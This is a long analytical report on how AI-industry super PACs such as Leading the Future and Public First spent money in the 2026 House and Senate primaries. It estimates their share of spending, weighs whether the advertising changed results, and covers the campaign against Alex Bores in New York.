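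Her loan should not be counted as spending, because most of it was still unspent three weeks before the primary. The campaign's spending by March 3 has to be estimated. It was at least the $606,135 above and at most $1,468,820, which the FEC's *Buckhout, Laurie* gives as the campaign's total operating spending by the middle of the year.

| Source of spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buckhout's campaign | Between $606,135 and $1,468,820 |
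| American Mission | $509,067 |
| Thank You For Your Attention To This Matter PAC | At least $90,000 |
| Eastern Carolina Conservatives Fund | At least $90,000 |
| 1st Conservative Fund NC | $22,789 by February 13 |

The last group's filing covers radio advertisements naming Buckhout. The minimums for the two groups above it come from WHQR, which reported that nearly all the outside advertising supported her.

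On these figures, American Mission supplied between 23% and 39% of the money spent for Buckhout. The share would be 39% if her campaign bought nothing in the last three weeks, and 23% if it spent nothing between the primary and the summer. Neither is plausible, and about 30% is a reasonable guess.

American Mission's one payment was larger than the combined $347,395 that three of Buckhout's opponents, Buck, Hanig and Russell, had left for the final three weeks. Buck's campaign had raised $314,520 in total by February 11, according to Ballotpedia. Rouse had lent his campaign $500,000 but started repaying himself in January.

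American Mission also spent far more than any other outside group known to have entered the race, yet it attracted little local attention. In its report on the result, WHQR named the three other groups in the table and called two of them top spenders, but did not mention American Mission or the AI industry.

Buckhout also had outside help in her 2024 primary. The Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC backed by House Republican leaders, had spent nearly $200,000 on advertising that promoted her by mid-February, according to WHQR's *PAC tied to US House speaker weighs in on NC primary* (2024). She won that primary with 53.5% of the vote.

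### The claim of credit

Leading the Future soon counted Buckhout among its victories. On April 6, when the network announced that it was entering more Republican primaries, Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had made the expansion possible. Fox went further, writing that the six-figure purchase had "put" Buckhout over a crowded field.

The poll gives little support to the idea that advertising caused a late surge for Buckhout. It ended three days before American Mission's payment, and she already led Buck by about six points among voters who had made up their minds. She won by five, so the undecided voters seem to have divided much as the others had.

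The advertising may still have had an effect. The poll's margin of error was 4.3 points on each candidate's share, so Buck could have been level or ahead in early February. Emerson also listed Hanig as "Robert", a name that some of his supporters may not have recognized. Without American Mission's money, the undecided voters might have moved toward Buck, who had spent nearly 20 years as a sheriff in the district.

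Buckhout beat Buck by 300 votes among people who voted early in person and by 3,112 among those who voted on March 3. The network could cite this difference in its favor, because people who waited until election day had more time to see its advertisements. But they were also exposed to more of her campaign's own advertising, and supporters of Buck, a well-known local sheriff, may have been more likely to vote early.

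The advertising would not have needed a large effect to decide the race. If 1,699 of Buckhout's voters, about one in sixteen, had chosen Buck instead, he would have won. In an electorate of 67,000, $509,067 of advertising could have changed that many votes, and research on advertising in other primaries gives some idea of how likely that is. But nobody can separate American Mission's effect from that of a campaign airing similar messages at the same time with more money. Leading the Future could fairly claim only that it had backed the winner.

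## March 2026: the primaries in Texas and Illinois

Texas voted on March 3, the same day as North Carolina, and gave Leading the Future many more opportunities. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), six Texas Republicans were giving up their House seats, and the state's Republican legislators had, at Trump's urging, redrawn five districts to favor their party. American Mission backed Republicans in four districts where no incumbent was running. Think Big backed candidates in two Democratic primaries in Illinois on March 17.

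### Four Republicans in Texas

Chris Gober received the most money, about $747,000. Nine other Republicans were running in his district, which stretches from Austin into east Texas. The Texas Tribune reported that he had raised $1.05 million by early February, more than four times as much as anyone else, and that Trump, Governor Greg Abbott and Senator Ted Cruz had endorsed him in December.

One American Mission advertisement presented Gober as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". Its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober himself was hardly more explicit about AI, telling Gold that he wanted to "champion" the "world-class innovators" in his district and help America win "the global technology race".

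Gober won 51.2% of the vote and the runner-up, Ben Bius, 14%, according to Branch Politics' *Texas US Representative, District 10, Republican Primary*. Gober was only about 900 votes above the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, had thought a runoff was likely with so many candidates. Trump had endorsed Gober, who would probably have won the nomination even if there had been a runoff. But American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, and that may well have spared him one. The same is true of the more than $200,000 spent by the Club for Growth, partly to tell voters about Trump's endorsement.

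American Mission may also have helped push one of Gober's rivals out of the race. Kara King, a suburban mayor who had raised more money than anyone except Gober, dropped out in January and endorsed him. She complained of "outside forces" that were "supporting a different candidate" but didn't name them. She could equally have meant Trump or American Mission, which had been advertising for Gober since December.

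Jessica Steinmann, a lawyer running in a district near Houston, got about $511,000. American Mission's television advertisement listed her promise to "promote and advance American innovation" alongside support for law enforcement and a more affordable life. Her website was much clearer about AI, with a section in which she called for cutting regulations so that the United States would stay ahead of China.

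Steinmann also had the support of Trump, Abbott and Cruz. She won 67.9% of the vote in a field of six, according to Branch Politics' *Texas US Representative, District 8, Republican Primary*. About 11,000 of her voters could have chosen someone else without forcing her into a runoff. American Mission's advertising is very unlikely to have changed the result.

American Mission spent much less, almost $130,000, on Jace Yarbrough, a conservative lawyer in one of the redrawn districts. He won 49%, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Ryan Binkley, a pastor and businessman who had come second with 22%, withdrew from the runoff on March 17, hours before the deadline, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Yarbrough talked about AI more openly than the others. He told The Texas Tribune that the AI race was "critical for us to win" and that making it easier for fossil fuel companies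 to get permits would help supply the power.

Trump had endorsed Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough. On March 3, the candidates he endorsed won 24 of 28 Republican nominations for Congress in Texas outright, according to FOX 26 Houston's *How did Trump-endorsed candidates fare in the Texas primaries?* (2026). A group that followed his endorsements and spent nothing would have had a similar record.

Trump did not endorse anyone in the Lubbock district, where American Mission supported Tom Sell. The group stayed out of the first round, in which Sell won 40% and Abraham Enriquez, a conservative activist, won 19%. It then spent about $579,000 on advertisements and text messages for Sell in the first weeks of the runoff. By waiting, it could choose a candidate who was already well ahead.

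In the runoff, Abbott and the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, supported Enriquez, while two Republican leaders in the U.S. House, Steve Scalise and Tom Emmer, supported Sell, according to The Texas Tribune. Sell won on May 26 with 64% of the vote, 32,239 to 17,932, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026). If everyone who had chosen another candidate in March had come back and split evenly between the two men, Sell would have won about 60%. The difference is weak evidence of the advertising's effect, because far fewer people voted in May. In Lubbock County, turnout fell from more than 46,000 to about 24,000, according to KTTZ (2026), a local radio station.

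The four sums add up to almost $2 million. Fox News put the network's total spending on the four candidates at $1.4 million, which is the sum for Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough, excluding Sell.

### Bean and Jackson in Illinois

Think Big's candidates in Illinois, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr., were former members of Congress seeking open seats that Democrats were almost certain to keep. Leading the Future reported to the FEC that it had spent $1,111,136.12 on each of them by February 13. The advertisements praised their records in Congress, including their votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Both had left the House by the end of 2012, long before Congress was debating AI.

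Bean had spent more than a decade in banking since losing her seat. She faced seven other Democrats, including Junaid Ahmed, a progressive entrepreneur. Capitol Fax's *Congressional TV ads begin to sprout* (2026) reported that in early January she had announced her own streaming advertisement, in which she said that she lost her seat "because I helped millions of Americans get health care through Obamacare". Think Big was repeating a message her campaign had already made public, which the coordination rules allow.

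The advertisements were about health care. But after Bean won, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that she "recognizes" the need for a national AI framework and that the group wanted leaders who put "innovation over doomerism" (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026, *Tech super PACs spend a lot, win less*).

Think Big spent $1.14 million in total to support her, according to Transformer. Elect Chicago Women, a group linked to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, had spent $3.2 million by March 13, according to Axios' *AIPAC's plan to sink progressives* (2026), and the crypto network Fairshake added about $550,000. Think Big's spending was less than a quarter of the three groups' total.

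Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. She led 40.7% to 28.8% when the Associated Press called the race, according to Sheridan, Johnson and Freitag in *Cook County Commissioner Donna Miller wins Illinois' 2nd District*. Think Big had added to its spending during the race, for a total of $1.43 million.

One reason for the defeat was Jackson's history. He had represented the district for 17 years until he resigned in 2012, during an investigation into misuse of campaign funds. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. Advertising helps most when voters don't know the candidate, and many of these voters had known Jackson for decades. An advertisement about his record in Congress may also have reminded them of his resignation.

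Miller also had more outside money than Jackson. Semafor (2026) reported that Affordable Chicago Now, another group linked to AIPAC, spent $4.4 million supporting her, three times as much as Think Big spent supporting Jackson. Fairshake spent more than $800,000 attacking Robert Peters, a progressive state senator in the same race who had supported crypto regulation. Weakening Peters may have helped Miller as much as it helped Jackson. If so, Andreessen Horowitz, a major donor to both Fairshake and Leading the Future, was paying for advertisements that worked against each other.

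Public First may have opposed Jackson too, but the evidence conflicts. Brown (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, spent about $1 million against him. That figure is probably a mistake. Transformer, which works from FEC filings, lists no AI-funded spending against Jackson, and a committee would have had to report such a sum within two days. In June, Fortune (2026) also reported that Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, believed the two AI networks had fought over the same race only in New York.

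Brown's headline that the AI and crypto industries had "mostly lost" in Illinois describes Fairshake's results better than Leading the Future's. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House primary. Think Big's spending on Bean and Jackson was about an eighth of the $20 million, and one of the two won. Still, Fairshake's defeats were bad news for Leading the Future, which had copied its method, because legislators have less reason to fear this kind of spending after seeing its targets win.

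### Public First's candidates

Public First spent the most in North Carolina's 4th district, where Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, challenged Democratic congresswoman Valerie Foushee from the left. Foushee was one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI. INDY Week found that outside groups had spent more than $1 million on the race by mid-February, nearly all of it for Allam. Jobs and Democracy then spent about $1.6 million for Foushee in the last weeks of the campaign. Foushee's own campaign had raised just over $550,000 by February 11.

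Its advertising presented Foushee as a progressive who stood up to Trump and opposed immigration raids. None of the advertisements mentioned AI, according to The Nation (2026), although AI was already an issue in the district, where a developer wanted to build a large data center near Apex. Allam opposed the project and called for a moratorium on data centers. Foushee said that she didn't support the project either, but that local officials should decide.

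Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, 49.2% to 48.2%. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," Allam wrote, as quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. The result can't prove that, since Foushee was the incumbent and had beaten Allam by nine points in 2022, when outside groups also spent heavily for her. But Allam would have won if a little over 600 voters had switched sides, and none of American Mission's March races was as close. If AI money decided any primary that month, it was most likely this one.

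The American Prospect wrote that there was at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest. Public First was also paying for advertisements about Josh Gottheimer, another co-chair of the AI commission, so an AI company was helping to fund advertising that benefited two of the three people leading the Democrats' work on AI regulation. Foushee said that contributions did not influence her work, and after the vote she named regulating AI as one of her priorities. Critics of Leading the Future similarly object that its spending helps an industry choose the people who will write its rules.

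In Texas, Public First's two super PACs supported three candidates, all of whom needed a runoff.

| Candidate | Party and district | Public First's spending | March 3 | May 26 runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican, 35th | Almost $480,000 before March 3 | Second, 27.1% | Won, 57.6% |
| Alex Mealer | Republican, 9th | About $234,000 by mid-March, over $400,000 by the runoff | First, 36% | Won, 68.3% |
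| Colin Allred | Democrat, 33rd | Close to $150,000 by mid-March | First | Won, 53.9% |

De La Cruz and Mealer both had Trump's endorsement, as most of American Mission's Texas candidates did. The Club for Growth also spent over $1.1 million supporting Mealer and opposing her opponent, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Allred, a former congressman, was running against his successor, Julie Johnson.

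Mealer was a surprising choice for Public First because she sounded more like a Leading the Future candidate on preemption, the issue that most divided the networks. Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, lists preserving the states' authority over AI among its priorities. Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law. In that framework, published in March, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

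Allred fit Public First's program better. He wanted a federal framework that would leave state rules in place. His campaign website also had a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude and presented as his puppy, that would explain his plans for AI. Johnson said the chatbot was spreading misinformation about Allred's record. Both candidates in the runoff wanted Congress to regulate AI.

### Why the advertisements did not mention AI

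Neither network's advertisements in the Texas and North Carolina primaries mentioned AI, and those in Illinois were about health care and opposition to Trump. Three months later, Wieder (2026) found in *'I got crushed'* that both networks had still "largely shied away" from the subject. The main exception was New York, where Think Big attacked Alex Bores for wanting to regulate AI.

The Texas Tribune pointed to polls in which most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers near them. On this account, the networks kept quiet about AI because mentioning it would have lost their candidates votes. Brad Carson of Public First gave a different reason, telling NBC News (*Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, 2026) that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people worried about the cost of living, corruption and whether the economy worked for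 them. He called those concerns "inseparable from AI", but his groups' advertisements did not make the connection.

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told NBC News that the network chose candidates by using a questionnaire and reviewing their public statements and records to find the "most pro-innovation candidates when it comes to AI". He described the debate over AI as "still in its infancy" and expected the public conversation to mature as people learned more. The network had a large advertising budget but did not use these advertisements to teach people about AI.

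The networks probably avoided mentioning AI both because it was unpopular and because voters had little interest in it. Lack of interest alone doesn't easily explain why American Mission wrote of "technology investment" and "American innovation" for candidates who discussed AI by name on their websites. AI's unpopularity should have been less of a problem for Public First, which was calling for stronger safeguards, but much of its money came from an AI company. Jobs and Democracy's website promised to support Democrats "who put people before Big Tech", and an advertisement about AI might have led viewers to ask who was paying.

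Interest groups concerned with Israel, crypto and the environment have also long advertised on subjects other than their own. David Weigel, who covered the Illinois races for Semafor, wrote that super PACs choose whatever message their strategists think will work with primary voters, regardless of what the donors want to achieve. Adam Green, whose Progressive Change Campaign Committee supports candidates who oppose corporate power, complained that in Illinois "corporate money" was making its candidates look like "fearless progressives". His objection applies most strongly to Bean, whom Elect Chicago Women portrayed as a progressive architect of Obamacare, a description Semafor called incorrect. The Texas advertisements mostly described their candidates accurately, as conservatives who supported Trump, but left out why American Mission was interested in them.

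Public First did mention AI in its advertising about legislation. TelecomLive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz* reports that in New Jersey, Public First Action showed viewers AI-generated women on social media and asked them to tell Gottheimer to oppose a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams. Leading the Future likewise left advertising about AI legislation to its nonprofit, Build American AI.

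AI became an issue in the campaigns even though the industry's advertisements left it out. Allam was still criticizing the AI money the day before the North Carolina primary. Her closing advertisement attacked Foushee for accepting help from a group backed by Anthropic, whose Claude model the US military had reportedly used in strikes on Iran, according to The Intercept (2026). Justice Democrats, a progressive group supporting Allam, also bought a digital advertisement about the AI money. Voters in the district heard about the AI industry's part in the race only from Allam's side, which the industry was trying to defeat.

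## April to September 2026: the later House and Senate primaries

On April 6, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for three Republican House candidates: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. According to Fox News, all three faced primary challengers in reliably Republican districts, where outside money "could prove decisive".

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $103,000 on McGowan, the president of a local chamber of commerce, who already had Trump's endorsement. The money could not decide the Iowa primary on June 2, because McGowan had no opponent, as KLEM's *Local candidates McGowan, Dawson to compete for Iowa’s 4th congressional district* (2026) reported. It could only help him in November or earn some goodwill from a man who was likely to be in Congress by January.

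In May the network moved into Senate races. It announced $750,000 for Andy Barr, a congressman running for the Kentucky seat Mitch McConnell was giving up, and planned to keep spending on him until November, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Later that month it told Fox News it would spend $2 million on Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, including $1.5 million immediately. Another $750,000 would go to two House candidates, Jay Obernolte in California and Amanda McKinney in Washington state.

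The spending pledged in these announcements totaled $5 million. By late October the network had spent about $4.8 million on the nine candidates' primaries, according to FEC records analyzed in The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Its spending pledges were therefore much closer to its filings than its fundraising claims had been.

The network often spent late, although it had promised advertising, mail and text messages to make sure its candidates were "defined early". American Mission made its first payments for Hern on June 5 and June 8, according to its FEC report, and Oklahoma voted on June 16. In Louisiana it paid for $88,913 of advertising on June 25, two days before the vote, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. In Wyoming, where Harriet Hageman was running for the Senate, no outside group had reported spending more than about $100,000 by July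 15, based on Legis1's figures, so most of American Mission's $333,000 for her must have come in the last five weeks before the primary.

### Who received the money

The network spent money on 27 candidates in the primaries from April onward. The table shows the 16 it spent the most on, using Sledge's figures.

| Candidate | Party | Seat | Spending | Incumbent or endorsed by Trump | Primary result |
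|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben McAdams | Democrat | Utah, 1st district | $1,130,000 | Neither | Won |
| Ritchie Torres | Democrat | New York, 15th | $1,110,000 | Incumbent | Won |
| Jim Kingston | Republican | Georgia, 1st | $960,000 | Trump, after the pledge | Won |
| Amanda McKinney | Republican | Washington, 4th | $779,000 | Trump | First of 11; top two advanced |
| Dan Koh | Democrat | Massachusetts, 6th | $705,000 | Neither | Won, 41% |
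| Andy Barr | Republican | Kentucky, Senate | $676,000 | Trump | Won |
| Julia Letlow | Republican | Louisiana, Senate | $667,000 | Trump | Won runoff |
| Rob Menendez | Democrat | New Jersey, 8th | $638,000 | Incumbent | Won |
| Jay Feely | Republican | Arizona, 1st | $616,000 | Trump | Won, 49.7% |
| Jimmy Panetta | Democrat | California, 19th | $599,000 | Incumbent | Advanced |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana, 1st | $590,000 | Trump | Won |
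| Joseph Morelle | Democrat | New York, 25th | $571,000 | Incumbent | Won |
| Kevin Hern | Republican | Oklahoma, Senate | $473,000 | Trump | Won |
| Lindsey Graham | Republican | South Carolina, Senate | $374,000 | Incumbent | Won |
| Harriet Hageman | Republican | Wyoming, Senate | $333,000 | Trump | Won, 64.9% |
| Barry Moore | Republican | Alabama, Senate | $330,000 | Trump | Won runoff, 55.8% |

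The other 11 received between $103,000 and $309,000 each. American Mission had also spent $686,580, in payments dated March 20 and March 31, to support Clay Fuller, who won in Georgia's 14th district, according to Transformer.

Nine of the 12 Democrats the network backed were sitting members of the House. Of the 15 Republicans, only Obernolte and Graham were defending their seats, and five were House members running for the Senate. One likely reason for the difference is that Democratic voters were more hostile to AI, and a well-known incumbent can probably withstand the AI industry's support better than a newcomer can. In a poll that Fox News reported in May, Democrats and independents were more likely, by double digits, to say that AI hurts than that it helps in every area the poll covered, while a majority of Republicans supported AI.

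In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the large technology companies, urged five Democrats, Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam, to disavow the network's endorsement because "Trump's biggest backers in tech" were funding the network. Clarke received $289,000 in primary spending, but the other four seem to have received no primary advertising. In May, when the network endorsed three more Democrats, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told Axios that it was building a coalition of people who believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside".

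In some of these races, other technology super PACs spent more than the network. The technology super PACs that Citation Needed's *Election results* tracks spent $2.83 million supporting Torres, and well under half of that came from Leading the Future. In the Alabama runoff, one cryptocurrency super PAC spent $1,001,356 on Moore in one day in June, three times American Mission's total for him. By late July, Leading the Future and Fairshake had both spent on a handful of the same races, according to Duong (2026), a researcher who tracks both industries' political spending.

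### How many were already favorites

At least 21 of the 27 candidates were already favorites when the network started spending on them. This count includes 11 incumbents defending their seats and eight more candidates, all Republicans, whom Trump had already endorsed. The other two, Koh and Michigan's Jeremy Moss, were Democrats running for open seats who clearly led in betting markets. According to Octagon AI, the markets gave Moss a 93% chance in late May and Koh a 79% chance in June, and the network seems to have started spending on them only after that.

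Several of the eight Republicans had other advantages. In Montana, the retiring senator, Steve Daines, withdrew minutes before the filing deadline and endorsed Alme. The day before the primary, Everett (2026) reported in *Why groups are spending big in Montana’s Democratic Senate primary* that both parties already saw the Senate race as one between Alme and an independent. In Wyoming, Trump gave Hageman his "complete and total endorsement" in December, shortly after she announced her candidacy, according to Jamal in *Trump-backed Rep. Harriet Hageman wins Republican Senate primary in Wyoming*.

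The test is rough. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a sitting senator, came third in his primary after Trump turned against him. Trump's support did not always guarantee an outright win either. Moore had it from January and still had to win a runoff, The Denver Gazette reported. In Arizona, Trump endorsed two rivals, Feely and Gina Swoboda, on the same day in January (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Trump announces dual endorsement for Gina Swoboda, Jay Feely in GOP primary*). By the July primary, only Feely still had his endorsement, and American Mission did not start spending on Feely until June 24.

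The Louisiana Senate race had no clear favorite in April, when state treasurer John Fleming led in some polls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Louisiana Treasurer Courts Trump in Competitive Senate Race* (2026). The network announced its support for Letlow only after she had taken nearly 45% in the first round on May 16 and needed just a few more points to win a runoff against Fleming. It had waited in the same way before backing Tom Sell in Lubbock. Another super PAC supporting Letlow then spent $4.1 million in six weeks, and her own campaign spent about $1 million on advertising, according to PBS. American Mission spent $667,000, less than an eighth of the total spent to support her.

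The six candidates outside the count are Kingston, McAdams, Barr, McKinney, Houston Gaines in Georgia and Johnny Garrett in Tennessee. Some of them may have been favorites too. Barr won easily, but Trump endorsed him only in May, the month of the vote, and American Mission may have been advertising for him already. Trump also endorsed McKinney at some point before the August primary, though Fox News did not mention the endorsement when Leading the Future's network announced its support.

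Garrett, a state legislator, beat former congressman Van Hilleary by 43.6% to 29.8%, according to Tennessee Firefly's *Tennessee Congressional District 6 Republican Primary*. WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, called the race one of the state's most competitive. American Mission spent about $287,000 on Garrett, but his own campaign had raised roughly $800,000 more than Hilleary's.

Because so many of its candidates were favorites, the network was bound to have a good record, whatever effect its advertising had. On July 9 CNBC counted 28 candidates the network had supported since the start of the year. Twenty-five had won, two were still waiting for their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. In the weeks that followed, Feely, McKinney, Moss, Garrett, Hageman and Koh all won or advanced. None of the candidates the network supported after March appears to have lost a primary.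 Public First had a similar record by July, having won 10 of its 11 races.

### Jim Kingston in Georgia

American Mission took more of a risk on Kingston, and spent more on him than on any other Republican in the 2026 primaries. The seat, on the Georgia coast, was safely Republican and was open because Buddy Carter was running for the Senate.

Kingston was a 35-year-old insurance broker from Savannah who had never run for office. His name was well known in the district because his father, Jack Kingston, had represented it for 22 years, according to Branch. He prioritized lower taxes and less government spending, and the Club for Growth, which supported him, also expected him to "slash regulations". That would appeal to an industry that wants fewer state laws, though it is standard language for a Republican candidate.

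The network announced its support for Kingston six weeks before the May 19 primary, when Trump had not endorsed anyone. It planned to advertise on broadcast and cable television, online and by mail. By the end, American Mission had spent $960,428, about two-thirds of the $1.4 million spent in the race by the super PACs that Citation Needed tracks. That was roughly half of the $1.9 million or so that Kingston's own campaign had raised, according to Prediction Edge.

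Trump endorsed Kingston before the vote, and Kingston won the nomination without a runoff. That makes the effect of the advertising hard to judge. A month of television could matter a good deal for a first-time candidate, and it may have helped him look like the likely winner when Trump was deciding whom to endorse. But the Kingston name and the president's endorsement might have been enough without the advertising. American Mission backed him before the outcome looked safe, which it rarely did in other races.

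### Dan Koh in Massachusetts

The network had no defeats after March. It probably came closest to one in the September 1 Democratic primary for the seat north of Boston that Seth Moulton gave up to run for the Senate. Koh had worked in the Biden White House and had been chief of staff to Boston mayor Marty Walsh. His main opponent was Tram Nguyen, a progressive state legislator.

Nguyen seemed to be catching up. In the last weeks she won endorsements from the Boston Globe's editorial board, the state's attorney general and two members of Congress, Ayanna Pressley and Lori Trahan. A rival who dropped out also asked her supporters to vote for Nguyen. GBH (2026), a Boston public broadcaster, wrote that she appeared to have built "a massive amount of momentum". Koh gained no such late endorsements, though he had video endorsements from Joe Biden and Kamala Harris.

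Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent $705,313 supporting Koh, according to Transformer. Groups that favor stronger AI safeguards spent $30,910 against him. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, gave $500,000 to a committee that opposed Moulton's Senate campaign.

Koh won with 41% to Nguyen's 29.5%, with almost all the votes counted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it a relatively easy victory and credited the Biden and Harris videos, mentioning the "pro-AI super political action committee" only in parentheses. Koh's campaign also had more money than any opponent's. The advertising may have helped him beat Nguyen, but he won by more than 11 points and might have won without it. Either Nguyen's endorsements had impressed journalists more than voters, or Koh's side had enough money to outweigh them.

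### $27.4 million in primaries

By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $27.4 million on the year's primaries. About 2% of that supported Buckhout, and about 30%, or $8.2 million, went to opposing Alex Bores in New York. The network also spent about $9.1 million supporting other Democrats and $9.7 million supporting other Republicans, and it spent nothing against any Republican.

Buckhout's $509,067 was typical for the 35 candidates the network supported, 17 of whom received more than $511,000. Public First spent about $23.3 million on the primaries, judging by Sledge's total for the two networks.

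Most earlier tallies are consistent with the October figure, given their dates. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted $23.5 million by June 22, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio. Citation Needed's *Networks* put the total at $24.7 million in early July. The network seems to have added seven candidates after that, who account for about $2.5 million more.

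*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the industry's political money, listed a total of $26.3 million by June 23, almost $3 million more than the OpenSecrets count from the day before. It may have included the $3 million that Leading the Future sent to its Florida committee for state races, which was a transfer and not advertising in a federal primary.

Counts for individual candidates also differ. American Mission had spent $220,617 on Hern when Oklahoma voted, and it spent another $252,901 on July 2. Citation Needed assigns the July payment to the general election, but Sledge's list includes it in Hern's primary total. Without that payment, the network's primary spending would be about $27.1 million.

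The second reason is that committees add to and correct their filings. For Gaines, Transformer gives $261,555 and Sledge gives about $281,000. A late or amended report would explain the gap. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its software checks for new filings every six hours and replaces the old version of any amended report, so its own total for a race can change from one day to the next.

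## December 2025 to June 2026: the campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future tried to defeat in the 2026 congressional primaries. The group spent $8.2 million against him, almost six times as much as it spent supporting any single candidate, and he lost by four points. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the AI law that made Bores a target.

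### Bores, the RAISE Act and the 12th district

Bores, who was 35, had represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data analysis company Palantir from 2014 to 2019. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district.

He was best known for co-writing the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act, which the legislature had passed that June. Its main requirements apply to the companies that develop the largest AI models, which must publish information about their safeguards. They must also draw up safety protocols against "critical harm", such as the use of AI to create a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and report incidents such as data breaches and dangerous malfunctions, according to Wright, in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political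 donations*. Newsday (2026) describes the dangers the law covers as "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people.

Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill considerably before signing it in December. Leading the Future opposed the original bill and accepted the revised version, but kept calling Bores's views extreme. It presumably objected to the stricter law he had wanted and to what he might propose in Congress.

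The 12th district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is also one of the most Democratic, so the primary would in effect choose the successor to Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Eight Democrats were on the ballot. Lasher, an assemblyman from the Upper West Side, had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and Nadler endorsed him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had a large following on social media. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, was a prominent critic of Trump.

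Lasher supported the RAISE Act and a pause on building data centers, so defeating Bores was unlikely to give the AI industry a friendlier member of Congress. The spending made sense mainly as a warning to other politicians.

### The advertising moves from AI to immigration

Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that he got a call on November 16 telling him a super PAC would spend "millions" to stop him. Three weeks later, the super PAC was promising to spend at least $10 million.

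Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent about $118,000 on its first advertisement against Bores, which ran in December. The advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Bores told Gold that a "handful of AI billionaires" were angry because he would stand up to them to protect jobs and children.

The next advertisement, in late January, switched from the RAISE Act to attacking Bores over Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Think Big initially reported spending $326,000 on it. Over an image of Bores's LinkedIn page, the narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the candidates in the district wanted to abolish ICE.

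Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, explained the choice of subject in an interview for Scola (2026), *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*: "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." He said the network would run whatever campaign was "most effective". Fairshake had used the same method for cryptocurrency, and the network returned to it after one attempt to argue about AI.

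Bores's lawyers sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter over its advertisement, but Think Big kept running it. In the letter, which City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) describes, the lawyers objected most to the advertisement's claim that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". They also accused Think Big of buying the airtime so late on a Friday that stations could not pull the advertisement over the weekend.

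Some of the background to the advertisement was true. Bores had worked at Palantir while it held an ICE contract, and he stayed well after that contract became controversial. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract, had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on, and had resigned over the company's dealings with ICE. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. A 2018 patent that named him covered a database system, and his campaign said the software was for reading large banks' loan records.

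None of this supports the claim that ICE ran on technology Bores had built. When City & State asked about the letter, Vlasto offered no evidence for the claim and called on Bores to disclose which products he had worked on and whether ICE had used them. This request suggests that the network did not know. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* quotes five current and former Palantir employees who considered the campaign opportunistic, some of whom thought the advertisements misrepresented Bores's record.

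The network was also open to a charge of hypocrisy because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican arm, not to Think Big. That was correct, but both arms got most of their money from Leading the Future.

Think Big spent more than two-thirds of the $8.2 million in the last three months before the June 23 primary. It had spent $710,772 by the end of January. Ground News' *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* gives a total of more than $2.4 million by about April. The total reached roughly $5.5 million in the first week of June and $7.6 million by the middle of the month.

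### Bores campaigns against the super PAC

Bores thanked the super PAC in November for its "partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation. In January he said his district had become "ground zero" for a movement against "AI oligarchs". A week before the vote, he called Leading the Future's spending "a credential" in The Nation and told other Democrats to see opposition from concentrated wealth as a sign that something real was at stake.

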